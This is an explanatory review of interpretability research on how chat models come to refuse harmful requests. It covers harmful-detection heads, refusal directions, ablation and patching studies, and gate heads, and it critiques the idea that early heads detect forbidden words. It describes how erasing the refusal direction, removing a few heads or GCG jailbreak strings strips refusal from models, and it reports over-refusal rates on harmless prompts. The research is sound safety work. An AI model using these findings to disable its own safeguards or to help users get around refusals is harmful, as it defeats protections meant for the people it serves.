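# Harmful-content detection heads in language models: does early attention trigger refusal?

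## The claim and the parts of a model it concerns

Developers train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. The two can be worded similarly. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to kill a person, but it should tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes this pair in a test suite built around harmless prompts that sound alarming. A Llama 2 chat model running with its original system prompt refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright.

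If the model answers one prompt and refuses the other, something inside it must differ between the two. Some researchers attribute part of this difference to a few attention heads, small units that copy information from some words of a prompt to others. A harmful detection head attends more to a harmful word than to the harmless word that replaces it in an otherwise identical prompt. In a popular account of refusal based on these heads, early layers detect forbidden words and the model then refuses, so a user can avoid the refusal by rewording the request.

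### Tokens, layers and heads

A model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model with 7 billion parameters and 80 in one with 70 billion. Every layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and both work by addition:

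vector after the layer = vector before it + attention update + MLP update

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each component's output stays in the stream for later components to read, unless one of them cancels it. The attention update is a sum with one term for each head, so researchers can remove a single head's term and see what changes.

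A head makes two separate calculations. It first compares the token at its current position with that token and every earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. These weights decide where the head attends. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix of its own, which decides what it copies. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the output of a head at position i is

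output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all positions j up to and including i

where a(i, j) is the attention weight, x(j) the vector at position j, and W the head's copying matrix. Anyone can plot the weights. The copied content is much harder to interpret, and *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls it the opaque half of attention. If a head at the end of a prompt puts most of its weight on "kill", the plot leaves open whether it is copying something like "violence", something like "verb", or hardly anything.

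An MLP transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) concludes from this that MLP neurons cannot directly detect which word of a prompt is harmful and can only work on signals already in the stream. That goes a little too far, since the MLP at the position of "bomb" receives the vector for "bomb" and could mark it as dangerous there. But the MLP cannot carry the mark to another position, because only attention moves information between positions.

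A head reads only from its own and earlier positions. The opening examples, "How do I kill a person" and "How do I kill a Python process", are identical through the word "a", so the model's vectors are identical through that word in every layer. Therefore, no component's output at "kill" can differ between the two requests. The difference arises at later positions and has to reach the position where the answer begins.

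That place is the answer boundary, the last few prompt positions before the model's first answer token. Chat software wraps each request in a template, and the boundary usually consists of template markers that follow the user's text. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed these markers in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B refused fell from 96% to 59%. The drops were smaller in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B.

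### How researchers test a component

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the vectors the model computes as it runs. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and training sets the weights so that the sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on the attention updates and the MLP updates of 36 models, and the attention updates had the higher average AUC in all 36.

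Ablation means removing a component, often by setting its output to zero, and measuring what changes. Chu and colleagues, for example, zeroed up to 5% of a model's heads, starting with the strongest detection heads. They then measured how much this reduced the contribution of the later refusal heads, whose output pushes the residual stream towards a refusal. A comparison with randomly chosen heads is essential because removing enough of any network will damage it.

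Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run. Weng and colleagues disturbed early attention, which shifted the model's internal leaning towards refusal. They then reset the later MLP updates to their values from an undisturbed run, which undid much of the shift. The disturbance in attention had therefore worked largely through the MLPs.

All of this requires access to a model's weights, so almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models, most with between about 1 and 30 billion parameters. There is little direct evidence about the largest commercial systems.

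### The refusal direction

To measure refusal inside a model, and not only in its answers, researchers often use a refusal direction. The idea became prominent with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the averages:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

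This gives one candidate vector for every layer and every template position after the request. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts. To erase it, they subtracted from each activation x the part that lies along r:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Across 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction at all layers and positions sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding r at one layer produced refusals of harmless ones. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined because yoga might be dangerous.

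Later work contradicts the word "single" in that title. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. It also found several directions that barely affected one another when removed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and many of these directions differed substantially. Erasing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% on requests that models decline for other reasons, such as missing information. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. A refusal direction is therefore useful for controlling refusal but doesn't fully describe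 it. A head could contribute to refusal along another direction, and a measurement based on r alone would miss it.

### Five premises

The popular account draws on several papers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, traced refusals of harmless questions to excessive attention to words like "kill". In the same year Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, reported that simple classifiers could separate malicious from normal prompts after only a few layers, and argued that later layers turn this early distinction into a refusal. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) joined the two ideas, blaming over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) on sensitive words and on early layers. Chu and colleagues gave the heads their fullest treatment, in which detection heads feed later MLP neurons and refusal heads. They had introduced both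 kinds of head in an earlier workshop paper, *How to Make LLMs Safer?*

Taken apart, the account makes five claims:

1. Some heads respond selectively to harmful content.
2. These heads lie in the early layers, roughly the first third of the network.
3. They respond to words, whatever the request as a whole is asking for.
4. Refusal depends on them.
5. Rewording a request therefore avoids refusal.

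Each of these can be true while the next is false. Heads that respond to harmful content could be halfway up the network, and Chu and colleagues found theirs across the early and middle layers. Early heads could still respond to more than a word, because a head reading from the end of the prompt can draw on a vector that already combines "kill" with "process". The standard test compares prompts such as "how to make a bomb" and "how to make a model", where the word and the request change together, so extra attention to "bomb" could be a response to either the word or the request.

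Refusal also doesn't have to depend on heads that react to bare words, if the model has another route from the word to the refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found evidence of such a route in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They added a single unrelated harm word to the end of prompts that eight models had answered, and refusal rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In Qwen3.5-4B, the one model whose mechanism they examined, the answer boundary attended no more to a harm word than to a neutral word in its place. Late MLPs contributed 73% of the resulting shift in the boundary's activation, and direct attention to the word contributed 1%.

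Information about the word can only have reached the boundary through attention, but a head can give two words equal weight and still copy different content from each. The information can also travel through positions in between. The MLPs can then amplify a small difference. Refusal in this model is sensitive to words, but the kind of head that the popular account describes does not appear to cause this sensitivity.

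Refusal could depend on detection heads even if a paraphrase fails to prevent it, because the same heads may respond to the paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues also took harmless prompts that models had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models, including Qwen3.5-4B. Successful rewording is therefore poor evidence for the heads too, because it also occurs where the answer boundary does not single out the harmful word.

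### Readable, responded to, acted on

Much of the confusion about these heads comes from treating three findings as one. Harmfulness is readable from an activation if a probe can recover it. A component responds to harmfulness if its attention or output changes with it. The model acts on harmfulness if that change makes a refusal more likely. A harmful detection head is defined only by its response to harmfulness, but the popular account is correct only if that response also makes a refusal more likely.

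Weng and colleagues trained probes on each update and also checked whether adding the update made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream. Early attention updates made them easier to separate. Probes could also detect harmfulness in MLP updates, but adding those updates changed separability very little or slightly reduced it, possibly because the stream already held the same information. To measure refusal, they translated the stream into scores for possible next tokens before and after each update, then compared tokens that begin refusals with tokens that begin compliant answers. By this measure, late MLPs contributed most of the shift toward refusal.

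Their comparison of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, most clearly separates detecting harmfulness from acting on it. Probes could already detect harmfulness with a high AUC before post-training, and post-training did not systematically raise it. The MLPs' push towards refusal on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, grew in all 18 pairs of models. The score for this push is a projection onto vocabulary, not a count of actual refusals. But since the probe AUC was already high in models with little or no refusal training, what the probes detect can hardly be the cause of refusals.

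*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar gap in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless prompts separated best around layer 9. The change that accompanies refusal kept growing towards the late layers and was nearly at a right angle to the harmfulness direction throughout. The model could detect harm across languages and still refuse unevenly between them.

Zhao and colleagues showed the same split within single prompts. Activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. At the last token of the request, harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused mostly fell among the other harmless prompts, and harmful prompts that it answered mostly fell among the other harmful ones.

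To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were different signals, they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The two signals are more tightly coupled in some models than in others. Adding the harmfulness direction at the most effective layer made Llama 3 8B refuse 94% of harmless instructions, but in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B it was much less effective than adding the refusal direction. Training can also weaken the coupling. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, it began to answer harmful requests outside the training set, but the harmfulness signal at the end of those requests barely changed.

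## How harmful detection heads are defined and found

In a December 2025 paper at NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM Workshop*, Chu and colleagues described detection heads as highly sensitive to harmful prompts. In a longer 2026 paper, they defined detection heads by the heads' attention to single words and added a third kind of component, safety neurons in the MLPs.

### The attention score

The search for detection heads starts from pairs of prompts that have the same length and differ in one word, such as a request to make either a bomb or a model "using everyday items". Chu and colleagues measure each head's attention to that word from the last token of the input. For each head they compute

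D = average over pairs of (1/|T|) · Σ (harm(t) − neut(t)), summed over all positions t in T

Here T is the set of positions where the two prompts differ, and |T| is the number of those positions, which is one if the word is a single token and more if the model splits it. The term harm(t) is the head's attention weight from the last token to position t in the harmful prompt, and neut(t) is the same weight in the neutral prompt. A head's weights add up to one, so D lies between −1 and 1. For single-token words, a score of 0.2 means the harmful word gets 20 percentage points more of the head's attention, on average, than the neutral word.

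The following weights are invented to illustrate the calculation for two heads and three pairs.

| Pair | Head A, harmful | Head A, neutral | Difference | Head B, harmful | Head B, neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bomb / model | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| poison / soup | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| steal / clean | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
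| Average | 0.26 | 0.06 | **D = 0.20** | 0.38 | 0.38 | **D = 0.00** |

Head B attends to the harmful word more strongly than head A does in every pair. But it attends just as strongly to "model", "soup" and "clean", so it probably attends to the main word of any request. Only head A qualifies as a harmful-content detection head, but someone who plotted attention on harmful prompts alone would have picked head B.

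D has no fixed cutoff. Chu and colleagues rank all heads by it and usually take the top 3%, which is about 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B. This method would select heads even in a model where none react to harm, because chance alone gives some heads a positive average. One safeguard would be to randomly swap the harmful and neutral labels within pairs many times, recompute D each time, and keep only the heads whose real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

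The score can also miss heads that matter. Many heads put almost all their attention on the first token of a prompt. If such a head leaves 5% for everything else, its D cannot exceed 0.05, even if all of that 5% shifts to a harmful word. D also covers only attention from the last token, so it would be zero for a head that attends to "bomb" from the position of "items" and writes the result there for a later head to use.

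### Refusal heads and safety neurons

Chu and colleagues use the same pairs to find refusal heads, but they take the measurements while the model writes its response. The response to the bomb prompt is typically a refusal, and the response to the model prompt is a set of instructions. At each layer, they average the residual stream over the tokens of each response and take the difference:

d = average over pairs of (mean stream during the harmful prompt's response − mean stream during the neutral prompt's response)

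They then score each head by how much its output points along d:

refusal score = average over harmful prompts of (mean output of the head during the response · d)

The dot stands for the inner product of two vectors, which is large when both are long and point the same way.

Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Here, d comes from the responses instead, so it probably also reflects differences in wording between apologies and instructions. The refusal score uses only responses to harmful prompts, so a head that adds the same amount along d to every response, refusal or not, also qualifies.

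The definition doesn't scale d to length one either, so heads score higher in layers where the two responses differ more. These differences tend to grow with depth, as more components add to the residual stream. The scoring may therefore partly explain why refusal heads turn up in late layers.

Safety neurons get a similar score. An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the vector at its position. It then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by this number and adds the result to the stream:

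safety score = average over harmful prompts of (mean activation during the response) × (the neuron's fixed vector · d)

The top 1% of neurons count as safety neurons, about 3,500 in Llama 2 7B. During the response, a neuron acts at positions after the prompt, so it can react to a word in the prompt such as "bomb" only if attention has already brought information about that word to those positions.

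A head can be both a detection head and a refusal head under these definitions, because D depends on where the head attends at the end of the prompt, while the refusal score depends on what it adds during the response.

### Layers, stability and specificity

Chu and colleagues applied the definitions to six open-weight chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Guanaco 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They used 51 prompt pairs. The detection heads were mainly in the early and middle layers, and the safety neurons and refusal heads were in later layers. Chu and colleagues give no layer numbers for the detection heads, so most could be in the first third of the network, as the popular account requires, or closer to halfway.

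To see how much the results depended on the particular prompts, they repeated the search on five random subsets, each with 80% of the pairs. The refusal directions barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 in every model (1 means the vectors point the same way). For heads and neurons, they measured overlap as the number of components two lists shared divided by the number that appeared on at least one of them. The overlap for refusal heads was 0.79 in Guanaco and 0.93 to 0.97 in the other five models. For safety neurons it ranged from 0.72, again in Guanaco, to 0.91. Guanaco's results may be the least stable because it refuses least. It responded safely to 64% of plain harmful requests, while the other models did so for 99 or 100%.

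They do not report this overlap for the detection heads, so it is unclear how much that list depends on the choice of pairs. The test is also mild, because two subsets of 41 pairs drawn from the same 51 share about 33 pairs on average. A fresh set of prompts could give a different list.

In another check, Chu and colleagues tested whether the heads react to harm in particular or to any unusual or difficult input. For three models, they measured how much the detection heads added along the refusal direction at the last prompt token. They compared harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test collection, with OR-Bench prompts, which look harmful but are safe.

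| Type of prompt | Llama 2 | Guanaco | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.065 | 0.112 | 0.276 |
| Alarming but harmless | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.082 |
| Ordinary harmless | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.049 |
| Difficult exam questions | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Math problems | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

The heads contributed roughly three to four times as much on harmful prompts as on alarming harmless ones, and least on difficult prompts. Chu and colleagues conclude that neither difficulty nor alarming wording explains the signal. The evidence is convincing for difficulty but weaker for wording, because the harmful and alarming harmless prompts differ in more than intent, and the harmful ones may contain stronger words. This check also measures what the heads contribute, whereas D measures where they attend.

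They also removed detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons together while attacking the models with GCG, a method that appends an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request. Removing the top 1% cut the share of safe responses from 75% to 2% in Llama 3, but only from 54% to 40% in Llama 2. Because they removed all three groups at once, the drop cannot be attributed to the detection heads. Their separate ablation and patching tests on the detection heads are better evidence of what those heads cause.

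### Harm, rarity or tone

In the workshop paper, Chu and colleagues described these heads as sensitive to harmful prompts, but in 2026 they wrote that the heads' main role is to identify harmful intent. D cannot show that the heads identify intent, because its pairs change the word and the request together. A better test would be a prompt such as "Explain how to make a bath bomb using everyday items", which keeps the word "bomb" but makes the request harmless. If a head attends to "bomb" just as strongly in that prompt, it is reacting to the word rather than the intent.

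A head's depth limits what it can react to. In the first layer, each position holds only the vector of its own token, so a head there matches the last token against "bomb" without any information about the surrounding words. Later heads can use vectors that already combine several words, and these vectors can reflect more of the request with each layer. It is therefore less plausible that a detection head identifies intent the earlier it is in the model.

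A head that reacts to "bomb" may be reacting to the word's rarity rather than to harm. "Bomb" is rarer in ordinary text than "model", and some early heads attend to rare words of any kind. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) identified a first-layer head in translation models that mattered much more to the predictions than any other head in that layer. In models trained on subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences that contained an uncommon token, and to one of the two rarest in 83%.

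*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar head in layer 1 of a language model. Its attention to a token correlated at −0.97 with the token's frequency, and it picked out words such as "Washington" and "email". The measurement resembles D because it used attention from the first generated token to the 50 tokens before it. If the harmful words in the 51 pairs are mostly rarer than their replacements, a head like this could have a high D without being sensitive to harm.

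Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with a different measure, which was built from harm words but also picked up something other than harm. They built a direction from the change that harm words cause at the answer boundary, then measured how far each of 71,583 words shifted Qwen3.5-4B along it. When they appended the words to ordinary harmless prompts, "proteins" and "phytoplankton" ranked high, although adding them did not change refusal. A word's frequency, length and number of tokens predicted its rank moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

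Harmful words also tend to be unpleasant. *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020) found that, in models trained to judge emotion, every head attended to strongly emotional words more than chance would predict. One head put 24% of its attention on very negative words, compared with about 15% for the others. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) used activation patching on open models and traced negative outcomes to early layers and positive outcomes to middle and late ones. Heads that react to rare or negative words could therefore also lie in early layers, so finding detection heads there isn't evidence that they respond to harm rather than to rarity or negativity.

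A matched control would help to settle this. For each harmful word, a researcher would put an equally rare harmless word in the same sentence and compare it with the same common word as before. Suppose "violin" is about as rare as "bomb", and head A from the invented example puts a weight of 0.28 on "violin" and 0.06 on "model". The difference of 0.22 would be close to the 0.24 for the bomb pair, which would suggest that head A responds to rare words. A weight near 0.06 on "violin" would support harm detection instead. Pairs with a grim but harmless word, such as "coffin", could test for emotional tone in the same way.

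Chu and colleagues report no control of this kind. Their difficult exam questions come closest, since such questions often contain rare technical terms. The detection heads contributed little on these questions, but a head that responds to rare words could produce the same result. It could attend equally to "bomb" and to a technical term, yet promote refusal only when it copies from "bomb".

### What the heads copy

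A high D doesn't show that a head copies much from the harmful word. As *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out, a large attention weight adds almost nothing if the content it multiplies is a very short vector. With invented numbers, a weight of 0.30 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.03, while a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.20. This happens in BERT, an earlier language model. Its heads attend heavily to the markers that separate sentences, but changing the size of those attention weights did not affect its predictions of missing words.

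Heads that contribute almost nothing are fairly common. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of spotting them in 14 models, including Qwen2.5 7B. For each input, they set the heads that looked inactive to zero and checked the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output was the best guide to which heads they could remove, and consistently identified inactive heads that attention weights alone missed. A head with a high D could be inactive too, although a head that is inactive on exam questions may still be active on harmful prompts.

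The opposite error is also possible, because a head that attends equally to both words gets a D of zero whatever it copies from them. This may happen in Qwen3.5-4B, where Zhang and colleagues found no extra attention to harm words. They appended 24 harm words, such as "bomb", and 24 neutral words of matched length, such as "garden", to 96 prompts, then added up the attention from the end of the user's turn to each word across all 128 heads. The average total was 7.17 for harm words and 7.36 for neutral words. Yet the vectors that the heads copy from the word's position distinguished unseen harm words from neutral ones with 92 to 98% accuracy. Once Zhang and colleagues accounted for the prompt and word, attention was almost useless for predicting how much refusal would change.

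In the residual stream at that position, 70 to 88% of the difference between harm and neutral words was specific to the individual word, so most of what a head could copy from there concerns that word. This difference barely predicted refusal. At the answer boundary, the component that all harm words shared was larger than the word-specific one. So even a head that copies a lot from "bomb" may mainly deliver information about bombs, which later components still have to turn into a signal that favors refusal.

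A total over 128 heads can hide a few selective ones. The top 3% would be about four heads, and if each put an extra 0.05 of its attention on harm words, the total would rise by only 0.20. The uncertainty interval for the measured difference, −0.61 to +0.28, includes a rise of that size. The harm words were also unrelated additions at the end of a prompt, while "bomb" in the standard pair is the thing the user wants to make. Only 8 of the model's 32 layers use standard attention. The other 24 mix information between positions without the kind of attention weights that D compares.

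## Other ways to search for safety-relevant heads, and the layers each finds

Chu and colleagues select detection heads by where the heads attend. Other researchers select heads by the effect of altering them, or by how much the heads add to the refusal direction. The heads found in these other ways range from the first layer to the last. These studies number layers from 0, so a 32-layer model ends at layer 31. A layer's relative depth is its number divided by the last layer's number. Layer 10 of a 32-layer model has a relative depth of 10/31, or 0.32, which is just inside the first third.

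### Swapping heads in and taking them out

In 2023, researchers used activation patching to look for refusal heads in Llama 2 7B. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", with objects such as "bomb" and "pie". They measured refusal by comparing the model's raw scores, or logits, for two possible first words of its answer:

refusal score = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure")

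They then patched activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones, one at a time, and checked how far the score rose.

Predictably, replacing early activations at the object's position made the model treat the pie as a bomb, and replacing late activations at the last position changed the start of the answer. But replacing activations in layers 5 to 15 at a template token after the request also raised the score. When the researchers replaced the layer 9 activation there, the model refused but still treated the request as one about pie.

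Most of this effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, at relative depths of 0.16 to 0.32. Swapping in the outputs of the six strongest heads pushed the model towards refusing harmless requests, and doubling those outputs made the refusals explicit. Suppressing the six heads on harmful prompts did not stop the model from refusing, because it had other ways to produce a refusal. A search that tests heads only by removing them might therefore have missed all six.

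Removal is the basis of the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, which Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. For a harmful prompt q and a head h,

Ships(q, h) = KL(next-token probabilities ‖ next-token probabilities with h removed)

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they become more different. It doesn't show whether the change made refusal more or less likely. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that almost any change makes refusal less likely. But a switch from "I cannot" to "I apologize" would also raise the score, even though both phrases can begin a refusal.

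A second version of Ships covers a whole set of harmful prompts. It stacks the model's final-layer activations into a matrix and extracts the main patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard way of summarizing a matrix. It does this again with the head removed and adds up the angles between the old and new patterns:

Ships(Q, h) = Σ φ(r), summed over the leading patterns r

Here Q is the set of prompts and φ(r) is the r-th angle. The Sahara algorithm uses this score to build a small group of heads, usually no more than five. It removes each head in turn and selects the one whose removal gives the highest score. It then removes each remaining head along with those already selected, adds the one that gives the highest score, and repeats until the group is complete. This took about 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate full answers for every head.

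In Llama 2 7B, most of the 1,024 heads made little difference when removed individually. The most important head was in layer 2, at a relative depth of 0.06, and removing it alone led the model to answer many harmful requests. The effect was usually largest with about three heads removed. With more removed, the model began to produce nonsense, which did not count as answering.

Zhou and colleagues removed heads in two ways. Flattening makes a head attend equally to every available position, so it still outputs an average of them all. Silencing shrinks the head's output to almost nothing. In Llama 2 7B, the ten highest-scoring heads under flattening overlapped very little with the ten under silencing. Flattening the top heads sharply weakened refusal, but silencing heads chosen with the dataset score barely changed it.

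Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads matter because they pick out harmful features, which a flattened head can no longer do. But a silenced head can't supply those features either. Flattening may instead do some of its damage by adding an unusual average to the residual stream, which later layers process incorrectly. The layer 2 head's score would then partly reflect this disturbance rather than what the head normally detects.

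These heads seem to learn much of what they do before safety training. The top heads in Llama 2 7B overlapped substantially with those in Vicuna 7B, a chat model built from the same base model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced only the chat model's attention weights with the base model's, it remained nearly as safe. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is already readable before post-training.

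Later runs of the search differ on which layers contain these heads. *ASGuard* (2025) applied Sahara with its original settings to Llama 3.1 8B and found heads in both early and late layers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, adapted Ships to models that take images as well as text. They also addressed a weakness of the original score, which can favor heads that matter for every prompt because it uses only harmful ones.

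Their version ranked heads on 100 harmful prompts that the model had refused and again on 100 ordinary questions about images. They dropped any head that appeared near the top of both lists. The ten highest-scoring remaining heads were concentrated in the early layers. However, two of the models they tested, LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-v2 7B, use language components derived from Llama 2 7B. If safety heads largely carry over from the base model, the agreement with the original result is weaker evidence than it looks.

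### Tracing the refusal direction back through the heads

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, started from a refusal direction and worked backwards. They computed it with Arditi and colleagues' method, which selected layer 12 in Llama 3 8B and layer 14 in Llama 2 7B. To find the heads that could feed this direction, they used a fact about matrices. If a head turns an input x into an output y = Wx, then

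y · r = x · (Wᵀr)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The head's output points along r exactly as far as its input points along Wᵀr. So each head's copying matrix converts the refusal direction into a direction in the layer below. Adding these up gives one direction for that layer, and the procedure repeats down to layer 0:

r(l − 1) = Σ W(h)ᵀ r(l), summed over all heads h in layer l

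Each head's score is how far its output at the end of the instruction points along the direction for its layer.

The calculation leaves out the MLPs, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The published formula also omits the direct path, in which an early head's output stays in the residual stream and reaches layer 12 without passing through another head. In Llama 3 8B, the score of a head in layer 0 therefore measures its contribution to refusal only indirectly, through a chain that includes a head in each of the next 12 layers.

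To sort the heads, Yin and colleagues compared the distributions of their scores on different kinds of prompt:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

where p₁ and p₂ are the two distributions. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no values. Yin and colleagues kept heads whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. They then compared plain harmful requests with versions disguised by a successful jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal. Some heads scored about the same on both. "Adversarially compromised heads" scored lower on the disguised versions, and "safety-aligned heads" scored higher.

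| Model | Layers searched | Heads searched | Stable | Compromised | Safety-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0–12 | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0–14 | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |

More than 60% of the compromised heads were in layers 0 to 3, compared with the roughly 30% expected if they were spread evenly over the searched layers. The safety-aligned heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. But the search stopped at the layer that supplied the refusal direction, so more than half of each model's heads were not examined. The results therefore show that some very early heads can contribute to the refusal direction, but not that most refusal-related heads are early.

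The earliest layers also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones poorly overall. Most heads in layers 0 to 2 scored similarly on both kinds of prompt, although the compromised heads there were exceptions. The separation was clearest in layers 4 to 9 of Llama 3 8B and layers 6 to 11 of Llama 2 7B.

At least one compromised head in each model is in layer 0, where heads receive only the vectors of individual tokens. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and the harmful ones from several safety benchmarks, so a layer 0 head could separate them by vocabulary or length without responding to harm. The number of compromised heads also depends heavily on the cutoff. In Llama 3 8B, it rises from 7 at a cutoff of 0.4 to 45 at 0.6.

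Some heads make refusal less likely. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a linear probe for refusal to trace the contributions of heads in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A small fraction of heads strongly lowered the refusal score on harmful prompts. A list of the heads that contribute most to refusal would leave these out.

### Finding a head that sets off others

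An early or middle head can add little to the output and still matter because later heads respond to what it writes. Frank (2026) looked for such gate heads in *How Alignment Routes*. He used pairs of sensitive and ordinary prompts, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall, and combined four tests:

1. **Output attribution** measures how far a head's own output favors tokens that begin a refusal over the token that begins the ordinary prompt's answer. The score is the difference between the sensitive and ordinary prompts.
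2. **Directional intervention** weakens the signal for sensitive content inside one head. It then checks whether the model becomes more likely to give the ordinary prompt's answer to the sensitive prompt.
3. **Activation interchange** swaps one head's activation between the two prompts.
4. **Knockout** removes a candidate gate and checks whether later heads contribute less to refusal.

Interchange produces two numbers. Let L(prompt) be how unlikely the model finds the ordinary prompt's answer after a given prompt, measured as the average negative log-probability per token. The gap is L(sensitive) − L(ordinary), and

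necessity = [L(sensitive) − L(sensitive, with the head's ordinary activation)] / gap

sufficiency = [L(ordinary, with the head's sensitive activation) − L(ordinary)] / gap

A head with positive values for both necessity and sufficiency is a candidate gate, but if it has little sufficiency, it is more likely to amplify a signal that began elsewhere.

| Model | Gate layer | Relative depth | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
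|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 17 | 0.49 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 5 of 6 tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 0.42 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3 of 5 tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.52 | 8.4% | 1.3% | 2 of 3 tested |

All three gates are beyond the first third of the network. Frank's table lists the Phi-4-mini gate at 33% depth, but that figure is inconsistent with the model's 32 layers.

Output attribution would have missed the Qwen gate. It ranked the gate 149th of 1,152 heads in a first set of 24 prompt pairs and 292nd in a larger set of 120. Attribution counts only what a head adds directly to the output. Suppose a gate adds 0.1 towards refusal, and five later heads add 2 each, but only when the gate's signal is present. Attribution would assign the gate 0.1 out of 10.1, or about 1%, although the whole total depends on it.

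These numbers are invented, and the real gate is much less decisive. Its necessity and sufficiency are small, though probably not due to chance. When Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measured effects 10,000 times, no run matched their combined size. In a small check on 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths. These are internal measures, and removing the gate alone in Phi-4-mini had no clear effect on its refusals.

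The Qwen gate attends to the sensitive word in political prompts and to punctuation in the matched ordinary prompts. This kind of attention raises the score D, so the gate, which is nearly halfway up the network, resembles a detection head. The later heads that strengthen its signal attend mainly to formatting and position tokens, so they would probably score low on D.

Frank ran the interchange test on only ten heads in Qwen3 8B, so the search could have missed an earlier gate. The prompts were about Chinese politics, and the model refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive ones. For most of them, the test therefore detected a shift away from the ordinary answer, possibly towards an evasive or slanted reply. The Qwen gate is weak evidence about how that model refuses requests for help with violence or crime.

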